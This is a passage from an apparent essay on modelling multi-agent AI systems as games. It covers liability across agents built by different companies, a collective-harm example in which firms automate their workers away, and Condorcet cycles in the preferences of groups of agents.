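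When nobody checks, any of the coders could have prevented the harm, so the game gives no reason to blame one rather than another. Courts still have to decide who is responsible. Anita Srinivasan (2026), a legal scholar, argues that the liability rules now taking shape for AI agents assume a single agent, but one company's agent often passes parts of a task to agents that other companies built. A game can show what would have happened if one of these agents had acted differently, but not which of them had a duty to do so. The safety lead helped because someone had decided in advance who had that duty.

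Institutions are harder to cover. Suppose that each of ten firms can replace its workers with AI, which saves the firm 3 units but costs all ten firms 1 unit each in lost customers. Each firm gains 2 units by switching, whatever the others do, but if all ten switch, each ends up 7 units worse off. This could happen even if each firm's AI served its owner faithfully. So a game can represent harm without a culprit, and it can represent a new law as a change in the payoffs.

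But a game starts with a list of players, options and payoffs, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues are concerned with how these change. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) similarly warns that present institutions assume oversight at human speed is enough, and that some institutions may come to consist only of AI agents. A modeller could include laws, and even people's preferences, in the state of the game. The modeller would then have to decide which preferences should count, as in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob and the conspiracy theories, but for a whole society.

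Another difficulty is that a group of agents may itself be an agent. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) adapt Kenton and colleagues' definition and require an agent to act towards an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. They argue that a group of fairly simple agents can together meet these conditions to a greater degree than its members do.

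A group may still lack a consistent goal. Suppose three agents choose between designs A, B and C by majority vote. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each agent's ranking is consistent, but the group's preferences form a cycle. This violates the transitivity axiom that Bowling and colleagues require, so no reward function can represent the group's preferences.

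The framework can still treat such a group as one agent, because the members' policies together determine what the group will do after any history. Someone could test that combined policy as Srinivasan and colleagues tested their sepsis teams, and find that it misses too many patients. To fix it, they would have to look at the members separately, since all nine ran on the same model and the improvement came from giving one of them a different job.
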